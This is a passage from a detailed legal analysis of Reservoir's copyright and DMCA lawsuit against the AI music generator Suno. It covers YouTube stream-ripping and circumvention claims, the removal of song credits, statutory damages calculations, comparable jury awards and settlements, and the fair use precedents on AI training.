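Saylor's ruling doesn't bind the San Francisco court, but *VidAngel* does. That gives Reservoir a more useful appellate precedent than the labels have in Massachusetts, where the local appeals court has never interpreted the provision, as Saylor noted.

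### Other rulings on YouTube downloads

Most judges who have considered similar claims over YouTube downloads have let them proceed. In April 2026, Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss the labels' claim against Udio, another music generator (*Order and Opinion Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2026). Udio had argued that YouTube's technical barriers work differently from DVD encryption. Hellerstein replied that the complaint didn't explain the barriers well enough for him to classify them, and told Udio it could renew the argument once there was more evidence.

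In January, the court hearing Reservoir's case let a similar claim go ahead in *Cordova v. Huneault*, a dispute between YouTubers. The defence had argued that nobody used a ripping tool and that screen recording could explain the copied footage, according to Slashdot's *Court Rules That Ripping YouTube Clips Can Violate the DMCA* (2026). Suno can't use that defence because it has admitted using YT-DLP.

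*This Week in the “DMCA Eating Copyright Law”* (2026), a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, criticised the *Cordova* ruling for treating public videos as locked without seriously examining the idea. It warned that small early rulings like this make a bad reading of the law seem normal. The warning is fair. Judges have repeatedly cited allegations about the rolling cipher as sufficient to start a case, but that doesn't mean several courts have independently found that the cipher controls access.

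YouTubers have brought many of the other suits, over videos that companies used to train AI:

- Snap must face such claims, as MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026) reported in August.
- Apple must too, according to MediaPost's *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026), published nine days before Reservoir sued.
- A California judge found it plausible that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had circumvented at least some of YouTube's protections, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*.
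- In New York, a judge refused to dismiss a proposed class action against the video generator Runway, according to Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*.

At a hearing in July 2026, a federal judge in Silicon Valley questioned whether the YouTubers' case against Nvidia was really a copyright dispute (Miller, 2026, *US judge questions if Nvidia AI training lawsuit is copyright dispute*). Reservoir can answer that question more easily than plaintiffs who sue only under section 1201, because its first count is for copyright infringement.

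An appeals court in New York may issue a more important ruling. Yout, a stream-ripping service, sued the RIAA in 2020 for a declaration that its service was lawful. A Connecticut judge ruled against it in 2022, finding that Yout hadn't shown that it didn't circumvent YouTube's protections. On appeal, Yout argues that YouTube doesn't restrict access because anyone with a browser can watch. The RIAA answers that Yout is confusing the right to watch a stream with the right to download the file (Van der Sar (2025), in *Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube’s Alleged Copyright Barriers*). The appeal was still pending when Hellerstein ruled in April 2026. A decision wouldn't bind the San Francisco court, but judges there would probably consider it.

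The cipher also came up in a Munich case about six well-known songs. CMS's *GEMA v. Suno* says that Suno got round the cipher to obtain music from YouTube. German law restricts circumventing copy controls as well as access controls, so the distinction Suno relies on in America matters much less there.

### Bot defences and the two SerpApi rulings

Reservoir's allegation about bot defences raises the slightly different question of whether a CAPTCHA or a traffic limit controls access, since these measures are meant to keep programs out but let any person see the material.

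In July 2026, two judges ruled differently in cases against SerpApi, which sells a tool for collecting Google's search results. Google protects those results with SearchGuard, a system that uses CAPTCHAs and other tests to detect automated visitors.

Google lost to SerpApi in San Francisco federal court. Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers permanently dismissed Google's claims over search results that contain no copyrighted content, because section 1201 covers only access to copyrighted works, PPC Land reported. The remaining claims failed because Google hadn't alleged facts showing that SearchGuard operated with the copyright owners' authority. The judge gave Google 21 days to amend the part about images in its information panels, according to Search Engine Journal's *Court Dismisses Google’s DMCA Claims Against SerpApi*.

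Reddit did much better in Manhattan with a claim about the same system, SearchGuard. It sued SerpApi and Perplexity, an AI search company, over snippets of Reddit posts in Google's results. The judge let most of the case proceed, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). SerpApi argued that a system can't control access to something people can freely read. The judge compared SearchGuard to a facial-recognition lock that opens a home's door for residents but not for other visitors.

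The results differed mainly because of what each company put in its complaint. Google said little more than that it had licences. Reddit described the terms of its agreement with Google, which restricted how others could use the posts and required protection against unauthorised access. Reddit also persuaded the judge that at least some of the snippets were creative enough for copyright. The Manhattan judge distinguished the Google ruling on the question of authority but did not reject it.

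Reservoir should be able to avoid both of Google's problems, because its songs are copyrighted and it says it licensed them to YouTube and the other services. But it should describe the licence terms on protecting the songs. If it pleads only that the licences exist, Suno could cite the ruling against Google, which comes from the same court. Amateur covers on YouTube could be harder, because Reservoir would have to show that its authority extended to protecting recordings that strangers uploaded.

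The Ninth Circuit has treated one anti-bot system as an access control. Blizzard, which makes the online game World of Warcraft, used software called Warden to detect automated players and keep them off its servers. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the court held that Warden controlled access to the live game, but not to the code and individual graphics on a player's own computer, which the player could reach without it. Reservoir could compare Warden with the tests that streaming sites use to detect bots.

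Reservoir would still need to show that Suno had to pass a test to reach a song. Websites often publish a robots.txt file listing pages that automated visitors should stay away from, but the file doesn't block them. In December 2025, a New York judge held in *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI* that ignoring such a file is not circumvention, according to Barry Sookman's blog (2025). Suno's alleged use of Bright Data's proxies falls somewhere between ignoring a request and breaking a lock. Reddit's complaint did list proxies among SerpApi's methods, along with false browser details. But if YouTube only slowed down or blocked an address that made too many requests, Suno could argue the song remained open to every other address.

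### Fair use and circumvention

Section 1201 doesn't affect defences to copyright infringement, "including fair use", but circumvention is a separate violation, so that clause doesn't give Suno a defence to it. In *Universal v. Corley* (2001), a case about software for decrypting DVDs, the federal appeals court in New York held that the ban covers getting round a technical barrier, not what someone does with the work afterwards.

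The Ninth Circuit hasn't decided whether fair use can be a defence to circumvention, a question it expressly left open in *MDY*. It held in that case that a plaintiff need not connect the circumvention to any infringement, disagreeing with an appeals court in Washington, D.C., which had required that link. The Manhattan judge in Reddit's case didn't choose between the two tests because Reddit's allegations met both.

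Suno would argue that without a fair use defence, a copyright owner could prevent fair use simply by encrypting everything. Congress anticipated part of this problem by letting the Librarian of Congress grant exemptions every three years to people whose lawful uses the ban would obstruct. The existing exemptions for text and data mining allow certain academic researchers to work with films and books, but they don't cover a company that trains a commercial music generator. The exemption procedure makes it harder to argue that courts should add a general fair use exception of their own.

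So Suno could win on fair use and still lose the circumvention count, which is why the labels want the claim. Complete Music Update (2026) explains that a judge in a case brought by authors against Anthropic had accepted that training AI was fair use, which made how a developer obtained its material more important. For Reservoir, the count also partly makes up for any missing proof about training. If Suno decrypted a recording of "Ring of Fire", it broke the law at that point, even if it later deleted the file without using it.

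Reservoir would still have to connect the violation to its own songs. Suno's admission that it used YT-DLP doesn't show which of the 1,050 songs it downloaded that way. A song that Suno found only on a site without protection would not support this count.

### What counts as a song's credits

Reservoir's third count concerns copyright management information (CMI), which includes the names and titles that accompany a song, the terms for using it, and identifying numbers. Bersh (2026) explains in *Beyond Infringement* that Congress wanted people who used works online to know the terms of use.

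Reservoir blames the scraping tools for dropping copyright management information (CMI), such as song credits. Gerencia also alleges that Suno trained its models to disregard CMI, both in training and in their output, to conceal the infringement.

Much of the information about a song on YouTube is on the web page, not in the audio file. The description might list the performer, songwriter and publisher when the file names none of them. If Suno saved only the file, it's unclear whether it removed the credits or just didn't collect them. In *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* (1999), a federal judge in California held that a search engine had not removed CMI when it copied pictures without the credits on the surrounding pages. Other courts have read the law more broadly. In *Murphy v. Millennium Radio* (2011), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia accepted a photographer's name printed beside a magazine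 picture as CMI.

Reservoir would have a stronger case if Suno received files or database entries containing the songwriters' names and then deleted those names. Suno's data preparation records should show whether it did.

### The two states of mind

Under Section 1202, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant removed the information intentionally and knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that the removal would induce, enable, facilitate or conceal infringement.

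The leading Ninth Circuit case, *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018), shows how demanding the second requirement can be. Two photographers took pictures of houses for estate agents, who shared listings using CoreLogic's software. The software removed the photographers' names and other hidden data from the image files. The photographers argued that this made it easier for people to copy the pictures unnoticed. The court held that they needed evidence, such as a past pattern of conduct, that future infringement was likely and not just possible, though they didn't have to identify a particular infringement that the removal would cause. They had no such evidence, and they hadn't used the hidden data to catch infringers themselves.

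The federal appeals court in New York also rejected CMI claims against the picture agency Shutterstock because there was no evidence it had the required knowledge or intent, according to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *McGucken v. Shutterstock*.

Suno could argue that, like CoreLogic, it lost the credits as a side effect of its software, which converted files into a format for training. Reservoir could answer that Suno's stated policy of leaving artist names out of its training metadata suggests it dropped the credits deliberately. But the policy may not help Reservoir prove the second state of mind, because Suno could say it omitted the names to stop users from requesting imitations of particular performers, which would make infringement less likely. The policy also concerns artists' names, while songwriters' names matter most to Reservoir.

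In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a group of authors alleged that Meta had removed copyright notices from books before using them to train its models. In March 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria of the San Francisco court let the claim proceed. He found it reasonable to infer that Meta had removed the notices to stop its models from repeating them and revealing what they were trained on. An internal message in which a Suno engineer gave a similar reason for dropping song credits would be far better evidence for Reservoir than the missing credits alone.

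### Does the copy have to be identical?

Many copyright management information (CMI) claims against AI companies have been about the output of their models. For example, a group of programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI, alleging that AI models produced code similar to theirs without the authors' names and licence terms. Courts in several such disputes required the copy to be identical to the original. EFF (2025) defended this rule, arguing that section 1202 covers removing CMI from an existing work, not creating a new work that lacks it.

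The Ninth Circuit heard the programmers' appeal in February 2026 on whether section 1202 requires a copy to be identical to the original, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Doe 1 v. Github*. The court ruled against the programmers on 16 September, five weeks before Reservoir sued. Mullin (2026) wrote in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* that the court had agreed with the EFF's position.

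This makes it difficult to build a CMI claim on new Suno tracks. A track that resembles "Papa Don't Preach" but has a different arrangement and no credit to Brian Elliot isn't a copy of the original with the credit removed. The ruling should be less of a problem for a claim about downloads, because if Suno copied an entire recording and deleted the credits from the file, the file still contains the same song.

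Claims about CMI in training data have had mixed results. In November 2024, a New York judge dismissed a suit against OpenAI by the news sites Raw Story and AlterNet because they hadn't shown that removing CMI from articles used in training had concretely harmed them. A year later, the judge in *Ziff Davis* allowed a claim of intentional removal. Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now* reports that a California judge dismissed a similar suit but gave the artist a chance to fix it.

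The CMI count also depends more on fair use than the circumvention count does. In June 2025, Chhabria ruled for Meta on fair use and then rejected the authors' CMI claim because, if Meta's copying wasn't infringement, removing the notices couldn't have concealed any. Suno would make the same argument. Reservoir could answer that the removal concealed or enabled some other infringement, such as keeping a permanent library of downloaded songs, but this would work only if the court found that the other copying wasn't fair use. If the court found that all of Suno's copying was fair use, the circumvention count, for which Reservoir claims $2.625 million, might be the only one left.

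## How does $150,000 a song become $157.5 million, and what might a court award?

To get the full $157.5 million, or $150,000 for each of 1,050 songs, Reservoir would have to win on every song, prove that Suno infringed willfully, and persuade the jury to award the maximum for each one. The minimum for the same songs is $787,500. Past verdicts and settlements suggest that even a clear win would probably bring much less than the maximum.

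### Two ways of reckoning damages

The US Code's *Title 17—Copyrights § 504* (2024) lets a copyright owner who wins choose between two kinds of damages at any time before final judgment.

Actual damages cover what the owner lost, plus any profits the infringer made from the infringement. To recover those profits, the owner has to prove only the infringer's gross revenue. The infringer then has to prove its expenses and how much of the profit came from sources other than the infringement. The award can be large when the dispute is about one valuable song. The "Blurred Lines" jury awarded Marvin Gaye's family about $7.4 million on this basis, and the judge cut the award to $5.3 million.

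A share of Suno's profits would probably be worth less to Reservoir than statutory damages. Suppose Suno had made $100 million in profit from a model trained on 20 million recordings, and a court divided the profit equally among them. If each of Reservoir's 1,050 songs accounted for one recording, Reservoir would get $5 a song, or $5,250 in total. Even if the court valued its songs at a hundred times the average, Reservoir would get $525,000, which is less than the statutory minimum. Reservoir could also claim the licence fee Suno should have paid, but it would need evidence of the going rate.

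An owner who chooses statutory damages doesn't have to do this. The award is between $750 and $30,000 per work, and the maximum rises to $150,000 if the owner proves willfulness. If the infringer proves that it didn't know it was infringing and had no reason to think so, the minimum drops to $200 per work, or $210,000 for Reservoir's 1,050 songs. Suno would struggle to prove that, since it knew it was downloading commercial music without licences.

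The law allows only one award per work, so Reservoir would get a single award for "Both Sides Now" even if Suno downloaded five recordings of it and used them to train three models. But the limit applies within a single lawsuit, to "all infringements involved in the action", so an award to Sony in Massachusetts for Johnny Cash's recording of "Ring of Fire" probably wouldn't stop Reservoir from getting one in San Francisco for the composition.

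### The jury chooses the number

Under Section 504, "the court" sets the amount it "considers just", but the Supreme Court held in *Feltner v. Columbia Pictures Television* (1998) that either side can insist on a jury. Elvin Feltner's television stations had kept showing Columbia's programmes after Columbia cancelled their licences. A judge awarded $20,000 for each of 440 episodes, or $8.8 million. Feltner won the right to a jury trial, and the jury awarded $72,000 an episode, or $31.68 million. The Ninth Circuit upheld that award in 2001.

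A jury has a lot of freedom within the range. It can consider the owner's losses, the infringer's gains and the need to deter others, and it can set different amounts for different songs. A finding that Suno acted willfully would raise the maximum but not the minimum, so a jury could still award $750 a song. A judge who thinks a verdict is excessive can offer the plaintiff a choice between a smaller sum and a new trial.

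### The arithmetic for all three counts

Section 1203 of the DMCA sets separate statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention and $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation of the rules on copyright management information. Reservoir's figures assume one violation of each kind per song. The table shows what Reservoir could receive if it won every count on all 1,050 songs.

| Count | Minimum | Maximum without willfulness | Maximum with willfulness |
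|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Copyright infringement | $787,500 | $31,500,000 | $157,500,000 |
| Circumvention | $210,000 | $2,625,000 | $2,625,000 |
| Removal of copyright management information | $2,625,000 | $26,250,000 | $26,250,000 |
| **Total** | **$3,622,500** | **$60,375,000** | **$186,375,000** |

Willfulness accounts for $126 million of the total. The credits count is worth pursuing despite its difficulties because its minimum award is more than three times the minimum for infringement. But the court can reduce or cancel DMCA damages if the defendant shows it had no reason to believe it was breaking the law.

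Damages for circumvention apply to each act rather than each work, so Reservoir could perhaps have asked for more. If Suno decrypted ten recordings of "Ring of Fire", that might count as ten acts. Counting one act per song is simpler and leaves Reservoir with less to prove.

On top of damages, Section 505 lets the judge order the losing side in a copyright case to pay the winner's legal fees, so Reservoir could end up paying Suno's. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, lawyers for the book authors who sued valued their work at about $27 million, including time they still expected to spend. Reservoir's case may cost much less, but if the jury awarded damages near the minimum, the fees could easily exceed them.

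### Was the infringement willful?

In the Ninth Circuit, infringement is willful if the defendant knew about it, was reckless, or deliberately avoided finding out. In *Unicolors v. Urban Outfitters* (2017), the court upheld a finding of willfulness against a clothing company that had used a fabric design without trying to find out who owned it. In *VHT v. Zillow* (2019), it overturned a jury's finding of willfulness against a property website that had reasonable grounds to think its licences covered the photographs it used.

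Suno can't say it thought it had a licence from Reservoir. Its best answer is that it honestly and reasonably believed training was fair use. Federal judges accepted fair use defences from AI developers that trained on books only after Suno had trained its early models, but the rulings still make its belief look more reasonable. The stream-ripping would be harder to defend this way, because a company might reasonably think it could train on music it had lawfully obtained and still know that YouTube didn't permit the downloads.

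A reasonable belief that its copying was fair use wouldn't spare Suno all damages. Congress reserved that protection for non-profit libraries, archives and educational institutions that copy works, and for public broadcasters in some cases. A commercial company that is wrong about fair use still owes at least the ordinary minimum.

Reservoir will argue that Suno knowingly took the risk. Music Business Worldwide reported that Reservoir's complaint says seeking forgiveness was "clearly more profitable than permission". An early investor, Antonio Rodriguez of Matrix Partners, told *Rolling Stone* in 2024 that defending lawsuits from labels was "the risk we had to underwrite", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno sued by Poseidon Wave Media*. Rodriguez also thought Suno needed to make its product "without the constraints" of deals with labels.

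These remarks would probably make an impression on a jury. But someone who expects to be sued may also expect to win, and Rodriguez was describing an investor's view of the risk. Internal messages in which Suno's staff discussed whether they needed licences would be much stronger evidence either way.

A jury might also treat songs differently depending on when Suno first copied them. The labels sued in June 2024, which gave Suno formal notice that major copyright owners considered its training unlawful. The jury might find that Suno willfully infringed the songs it first copied for v4 but be less sure about those it copied for the beta.

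### Registration dates

Under section 412, an owner normally can't get statutory damages or legal fees if the infringement began before the owner registered the work, unless the owner registered it within three months of publication. The published accounts of Reservoir's complaint don't give the songs' registration dates.

"Ring of Fire" and "In the Mood" should qualify for statutory damages, since their owners had decades to register them before Suno existed. Reservoir could have trouble with newer songs, or with old ones that an earlier publisher failed to register. In *Derek Andrew v. Poof Apparel* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that similar infringements in a series all count as beginning on the date of the first. So if Suno first copied a song in 2023 and Reservoir registered it in 2024, Reservoir might get no statutory damages even for copies made in 2026. It could argue that collecting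 music for a new model was a separate infringement, but Suno would argue that it was a continuation of the first.

Each song Reservoir lost this way would take $150,000 off the maximum, though it could still claim actual damages for those songs. Section 412 doesn't apply to the DMCA counts, so Gerencia 360 Music could include its 730 unregistered works in those counts. Together with its 444 registered works, they bring its DMCA claims to $2.935 million for circumvention and $29.35 million for removing copyright management information.

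### When several songs count as one work

All the parts of a compilation count as one work for statutory damages. Courts disagree about whether this means one award per album or one per song.

A Texas jury awarded record companies $46.8 million against the internet provider Grande in 2022, or $33,333 for each of 1,403 recordings. In 2024 the federal appeals court in New Orleans threw out the award because many of the recordings came from the same albums, and each album counted as only one work. Reservoir's complaint names four Evanescence songs. If all four came from one album and a judge followed that approach, the maximum award for them would fall from $600,000 to $150,000.

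The Ninth Circuit's test is more favorable to copyright owners. It asks whether each item has economic value of its own, so the court counted Columbia's television episodes separately. In a second *VHT v. Zillow* ruling, in 2023, it counted photographs separately even though VHT had registered them together as a database. Publishers routinely license individual songs, so Reservoir should be able to meet this test.

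### The constitutional limit

An award can also be so large that it violates the constitutional guarantee of due process. In *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway v. Williams* (1919), the Supreme Court said a penalty was unconstitutional only if it was wholly disproportionate to the offence and obviously unreasonable. The Court upheld penalties of $75 each against a railway that had overcharged two passengers 66 cents each.

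Defendants in music cases have had little success with this argument. Three successive juries awarded damages of $9,250, $80,000 and then $62,500 a song against Jammie Thomas-Rasset, who had shared 24 songs online. The trial judge cut each of the two later awards to $2,250 a song. In 2012 the federal appeals court in St. Louis reinstated the first jury's total of $222,000 and found it constitutional, although each song sold for about a dollar.

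The Ninth Circuit has been more willing to look at the total. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), a company had made about 1.85 million illegal automated phone calls, and the minimum of $500 a call came to $925 million. The court held that a total could be unconstitutional even when the amount for each violation was lawful, and told the trial judge to reconsider the award. Suno would cite this case, but $157.5 million is less extreme for a company that investors valued at $5.4 billion in June. A judge worried about the size of the award would probably reduce it on non-constitutional grounds first.

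### The Bartz settlement

Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz*. Lawyers on both sides called it the largest copyright recovery in US history, according to The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement*. The *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, dated 20 July 2026, puts the payment at about $3,000 for each of 482,460 books, before fees and costs.

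Two groups of lawyers have appealed, but only over the fees, according to Mealey's *Firms Appeal Attorney Fee Portion Of $1.5B Copyright Settlement With Anthropic* (2026). The Anthropic Copyright Settlement website gave the week of 23 November as the expected date for the first payments, which will cover about 70 percent of each award. The rest will follow after Anthropic makes its final payment into the fund.

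At $3,000 a song, Reservoir would get $3.15 million, two percent of what it seeks on its copyright count. The judge noted that $3,000 was four times the $750 minimum. Quoting an earlier ruling, she described that minimum as the most common award in copyright cases. Some authors objected that $3,000 was far too low when the law allowed up to $150,000. She replied that they might have lost at trial, and that a multibillion-dollar verdict would have been open to constitutional challenge.

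The Bartz rate is only a rough guide for Reservoir. The settlement paid for books that Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries. The court had already found that training on books was fair use, and Anthropic said it had used none of the pirated files to train its commercial models. Reservoir is suing over training as well as downloading.

The rate was probably also lower because there were so many works. At $150,000 a book, Anthropic would have owed $72 billion. A plaintiff with 1,050 songs can ask for much more per work without threatening to bankrupt the defendant. But the authors had a court ruling in their favor on the pirated library before they settled, and Reservoir doesn't have one against Suno.

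### What juries have awarded

The largest music verdict was $1 billion in *Cox v. Sony*, or almost $100,000 per infringement, according to *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits* (Stohr, 2026). The case covered 10,017 works, according to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026), so the award was about $99,830 per work. The jurors may well have picked the round total first and then divided it.

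The labels never collected those damages from Cox. A federal appeals court in Virginia overturned one of the two grounds for holding Cox liable and ordered a new trial on damages, according to Orrick's *Cox Communications Secures Historic Supreme Court Victory in Internet Copyright Case* (2026). Insurance Journal's *US Supreme Court Backs Cox in Fight Over Pirated Music* (2026) reported that Cox said the new trial could have cost it up to $1.5 billion. The Supreme Court then found that Cox wasn't liable.

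Applied to Reservoir's 1,050 songs, the rates from these and other cases give very different totals:

| Case | Works | Per work | For 1,050 songs | Outcome |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic*, settlement | 482,460 | About $3,000 | $3.15 million | Approved in 2026 |
| *Capitol v. Thomas-Rasset*, first jury | 24 | $9,250 | $9.7 million | Upheld in 2012 |
| *BMG v. Cox* | 1,397 | About $17,900 | $18.8 million | Overturned in 2018, then settled |
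| *Sony BMG v. Tenenbaum* | 30 | $22,500 | $23.6 million | Upheld in 2013 |
| *UMG v. Grande* | 1,403 | $33,333 | $35.0 million | Award overturned in 2024 |
| *Columbia v. Feltner*, jury | 440 | $72,000 | $75.6 million | Upheld in 2001 |
| *Sony v. Cox* | 10,017 | About $99,830 | $104.8 million | Award overturned in 2024, liability in 2026 |

Courts overturned all three verdicts against internet providers on appeal because of problems with the grounds for liability, the jury instructions or the way the works were counted, not because the amount per song was too high. So these cases don't show that $100,000 a song is too much for a company that did the copying itself, as Reservoir says Suno did.

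*BMG v. Cox* is the closest match in some ways, because a music publisher sued over a similar number of compositions. The jury found willful infringement but awarded only about 12 percent of the maximum. Every jury in the table found willfulness, and none awarded $150,000 a work, though the maximum was $100,000 when Feltner's stations infringed.

If Reservoir proved willfulness, an award in the tens of millions of dollars would fit this record better than $157.5 million. Without willfulness, the maximum is $31.5 million, and a few million seems more likely. These estimates are loose, since the three jury awards in Thomas-Rasset differed by a factor of almost nine over the same songs.

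### How the other claims compare

Because the ceiling is the same in every case, differences between the headline claims mostly reflect the number of works:

| Lawsuit | Works | At $750 each | At $150,000 each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Labels v. Suno, 2024 | 560 | $420,000 | $84 million |
| Labels v. Suno, 2026 | 60,202 | $45.2 million | $9.03 billion |
| Reservoir v. Suno | 1,050 | $787,500 | $157.5 million |
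| Round Hill v. Suno | 500 | $375,000 | $75 million |
| Gerencia v. Suno | 444 | $333,000 | $66.6 million |
| Reservoir v. Anthropic | 853 | $639,750 | $127.95 million |

Round Hill says its claim against Suno could approach or exceed $1 billion, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Round Hill is suing Suno and Anthropic for up to $1B apiece*. At the maximum of $150,000 per work, reaching $1 billion would require about 6,667 works. Round Hill has listed 500 so far and says it may add ten thousand or more.

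A judge might refuse to let a plaintiff add works late in a case. In June 2026 Judge Hellerstein refused to let Sony add 30,442 recordings to its suit against Udio, which left 333, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future of AI*. That cut the most Udio could owe in the suit from about $4.6 billion to $50 million, though Sony could still sue separately over the other recordings. Suno has accused music companies of following a "standard playbook" of suing over a few representative works and then greatly expanding the list. Reservoir has avoided this argument, at least for now, by naming all 1,050 songs at the start.

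The labels' second claim could destroy Suno because the maximum award is well above the company's $5.4 billion valuation. Reservoir's maximum award for all three counts is about 3.5 percent of that valuation. Suno could probably survive paying that, but not if every other publisher won at the same rate.

### Should AI companies face awards like these?

The main argument for large awards is deterrence. If a company that copies without permission pays only what a licence would have cost, it has little reason to ask first. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell's *Punitive Damages* (1998) argues that damages should equal the harm divided by the chance that the wrongdoer will have to pay for it. If a licence is worth $3,000 and one infringer in ten has to pay, the award should be $30,000.

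This supports awarding more than the licence fee when a company keeps its training data secret, as Suno did, because most owners may never learn that it used their work. But the same formula justifies $150,000 for a $3,000 licence only if the company has a one in fifty chance of having to pay. That is hard to believe of a company facing this many lawsuits, although the chance may have looked much smaller in 2023.

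Statutory damages also help when nobody can measure the loss. No one knows how much "Lush Life" contributed to a Suno model, and Suno holds most of the evidence. It seems unfair to let the company benefit from that uncertainty.

Pamela Samuelson and Tara Wheatland made the best-known case against the present system in *Statutory Damages in Copyright Law* (2009). They argued that judges and juries get almost no guidance on where in the range to set an award, and that awards are often arbitrary and sometimes grossly excessive. The paper predates the generative AI cases, but training makes the problem worse because it uses so many works at once. If Suno owed the minimum of $750 for each of 20 million registered works, it would owe $15 billion, nearly three times its valuation, even without a finding that it had acted willfully.

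Sums like that can also force a defendant with a good case to settle. A company with a ten percent chance of losing $9 billion faces an expected loss of $900 million, more than twice what Suno raised in June. It may settle even if it thinks training is fair use, and the courts may then never decide the question. The money also goes only to owners who registered on time, so if two songs contributed equally to a model, one owner could receive $150,000 and the other nothing.

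These objections are stronger against the labels' $9 billion claim than against Reservoir's. A jury can award Reservoir a few thousand dollars a song, or tens of thousands, without ruining Suno. The greater difficulty is that the statute doesn't specify how jurors should choose between those amounts. In 2016 the US Department of Commerce recommended that Congress give them a list of factors, including whether the total for many works was in proportion to the overall harm, but Section 504 still doesn't have one.

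## Could fair use defeat the claim?

Fair use could defeat Reservoir's copyright count, but Suno has a harder case than the AI companies that won with this defence in 2025. Those companies trained chatbots on books, while Suno trained on songs to generate new songs, which its customers can use in some places where they might have licensed an existing one. By early November 2026, no US court had decided whether training a music generator is fair use.

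Under section 107 of the Copyright Act, courts weigh four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
2. the nature of the copyrighted work
3. how much of the work the defendant used, and how important that part was
4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work or on its value

Courts usually concentrate on the first and fourth fair use factors. Suno has the burden of proof. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court held that judges make the final decision on fair use, though a jury may have to settle disputed facts first.

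Fair use might cover some of Suno's copies and not others. If the training was fair but the library of downloaded songs wasn't, Reservoir could still ask for up to $150,000 a song for the library alone. To defeat the whole count, Suno has to justify every kind of copying that Reservoir can prove.

### Why Suno copied the songs

The first factor depends largely on whether a use is transformative, meaning it has a new purpose or character and doesn't simply replace the original. Suno's best argument is that nobody listened to its training copies. Its software measured patterns in them, and the resulting model makes new songs. In its 2024 answer to the labels, Suno described the copying as part of a technical process the public never sees. It also wrote, in a blog post that techyes quoted, that "learning is not infringing."

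The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Sega v. Accolade* (1992) helps Suno. Accolade copied Sega's games to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console, and the court found fair use even though the new games competed with Sega's. Reservoir can answer that Accolade wanted technical details that copyright didn't protect and had no other way to get them. Suno copied songs to learn what makes a song sound good, which is partly expression that copyright protects.

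Reservoir's best precedent is *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). Andy Warhol had made a portrait of the musician Prince from Lynn Goldsmith's photograph, and his foundation licensed the portrait to a magazine. The Supreme Court held that the first fair use factor favored Goldsmith because she also licensed her photographs of Prince to magazines. Reservoir can argue that its songs and Suno's both entertain listeners and accompany films and advertisements. The strength of that comparison depends on whether the judge focuses on the training copies, which nobody hears, or on the product Suno made them for.

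In its May 2025 report on AI training, the US Copyright Office considered what a model is used to make, with music as an example. It wrote that training a model on recordings to make new recordings is "at best, modestly transformative", because the new recordings are meant to fill the same place in the market. Training a model to remove distortion from recordings would be more transformative. The Office thought that some training would qualify as fair use and some would not, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) noted.

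The Office released a pre-publication version of the report the day before the Trump administration dismissed the Office's head, Shira Perlmutter. Judges don't have to follow the report, but its example is very close to what Suno does.

### What Suno took

The second factor favors Reservoir, because copyright protects creative works more strongly than factual ones. Suno can argue that its model learned unprotected features, such as common chords and rhythms, and that the songs were already public. But this factor rarely decides a case. The authors in both 2025 cases won this factor and still lost on training.

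On the third factor, Suno has to explain why it copied whole songs. It can say that a model can't learn from fragments how a chorus follows a verse, and that the amount that reaches the public matters more than the amount copied. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), a federal appeals court in New York let Google scan entire books because people searching them saw only short extracts. Reservoir can point to the tracks that followed "Johnny B. Goode" as evidence that Suno sometimes gives its users more than fragments. Suno would reply that the labels got those tracks by typing in the original lyrics.

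In the music publishers' lawsuit over lyrics, Anthropic says it trained its model Claude on the lyrics along with billions of other copyrighted works, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). Anthropic also says it had no particular need for these publishers' lyrics, and the publishers answer that this defeats its fair use defence, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026).

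Reservoir could likewise argue that if leaving out "Lush Life" would have made no difference to Suno's model, Suno had little reason to copy it without permission. Suno could answer that the same is true of any single song, but that a model still needs a great many songs.

### The two 2025 rulings on books

Two judges of the court where Reservoir is suing ruled on AI training within two days of each other in June 2025.

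In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites. It had also bought printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Judge William Alsup held that training Claude and keeping scans of the purchased books were both fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. He considered training highly transformative and stressed that the authors who sued didn't claim that Claude gave users copies of their books.

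Reservoir doesn't appear to claim that Suno's outputs infringe its copyrights either, which makes its case look more like *Bartz*. Reservoir could still use those outputs as evidence of the purpose of the training.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated books. Judge Vince Chhabria also found the training highly transformative. Llama produced no more than about 50 words from any of their books, even with prompts meant to make it repeat its training data. He ruled for Meta, but only because the authors had made the wrong arguments and had no evidence for the right one. He wrote that training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances because of the harm to the market for them.

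Anthropic's settlement ended *Bartz* before an appeals court could review the fair use ruling. Neither decision binds the judge in Reservoir's case.

### The first appeals court ruling

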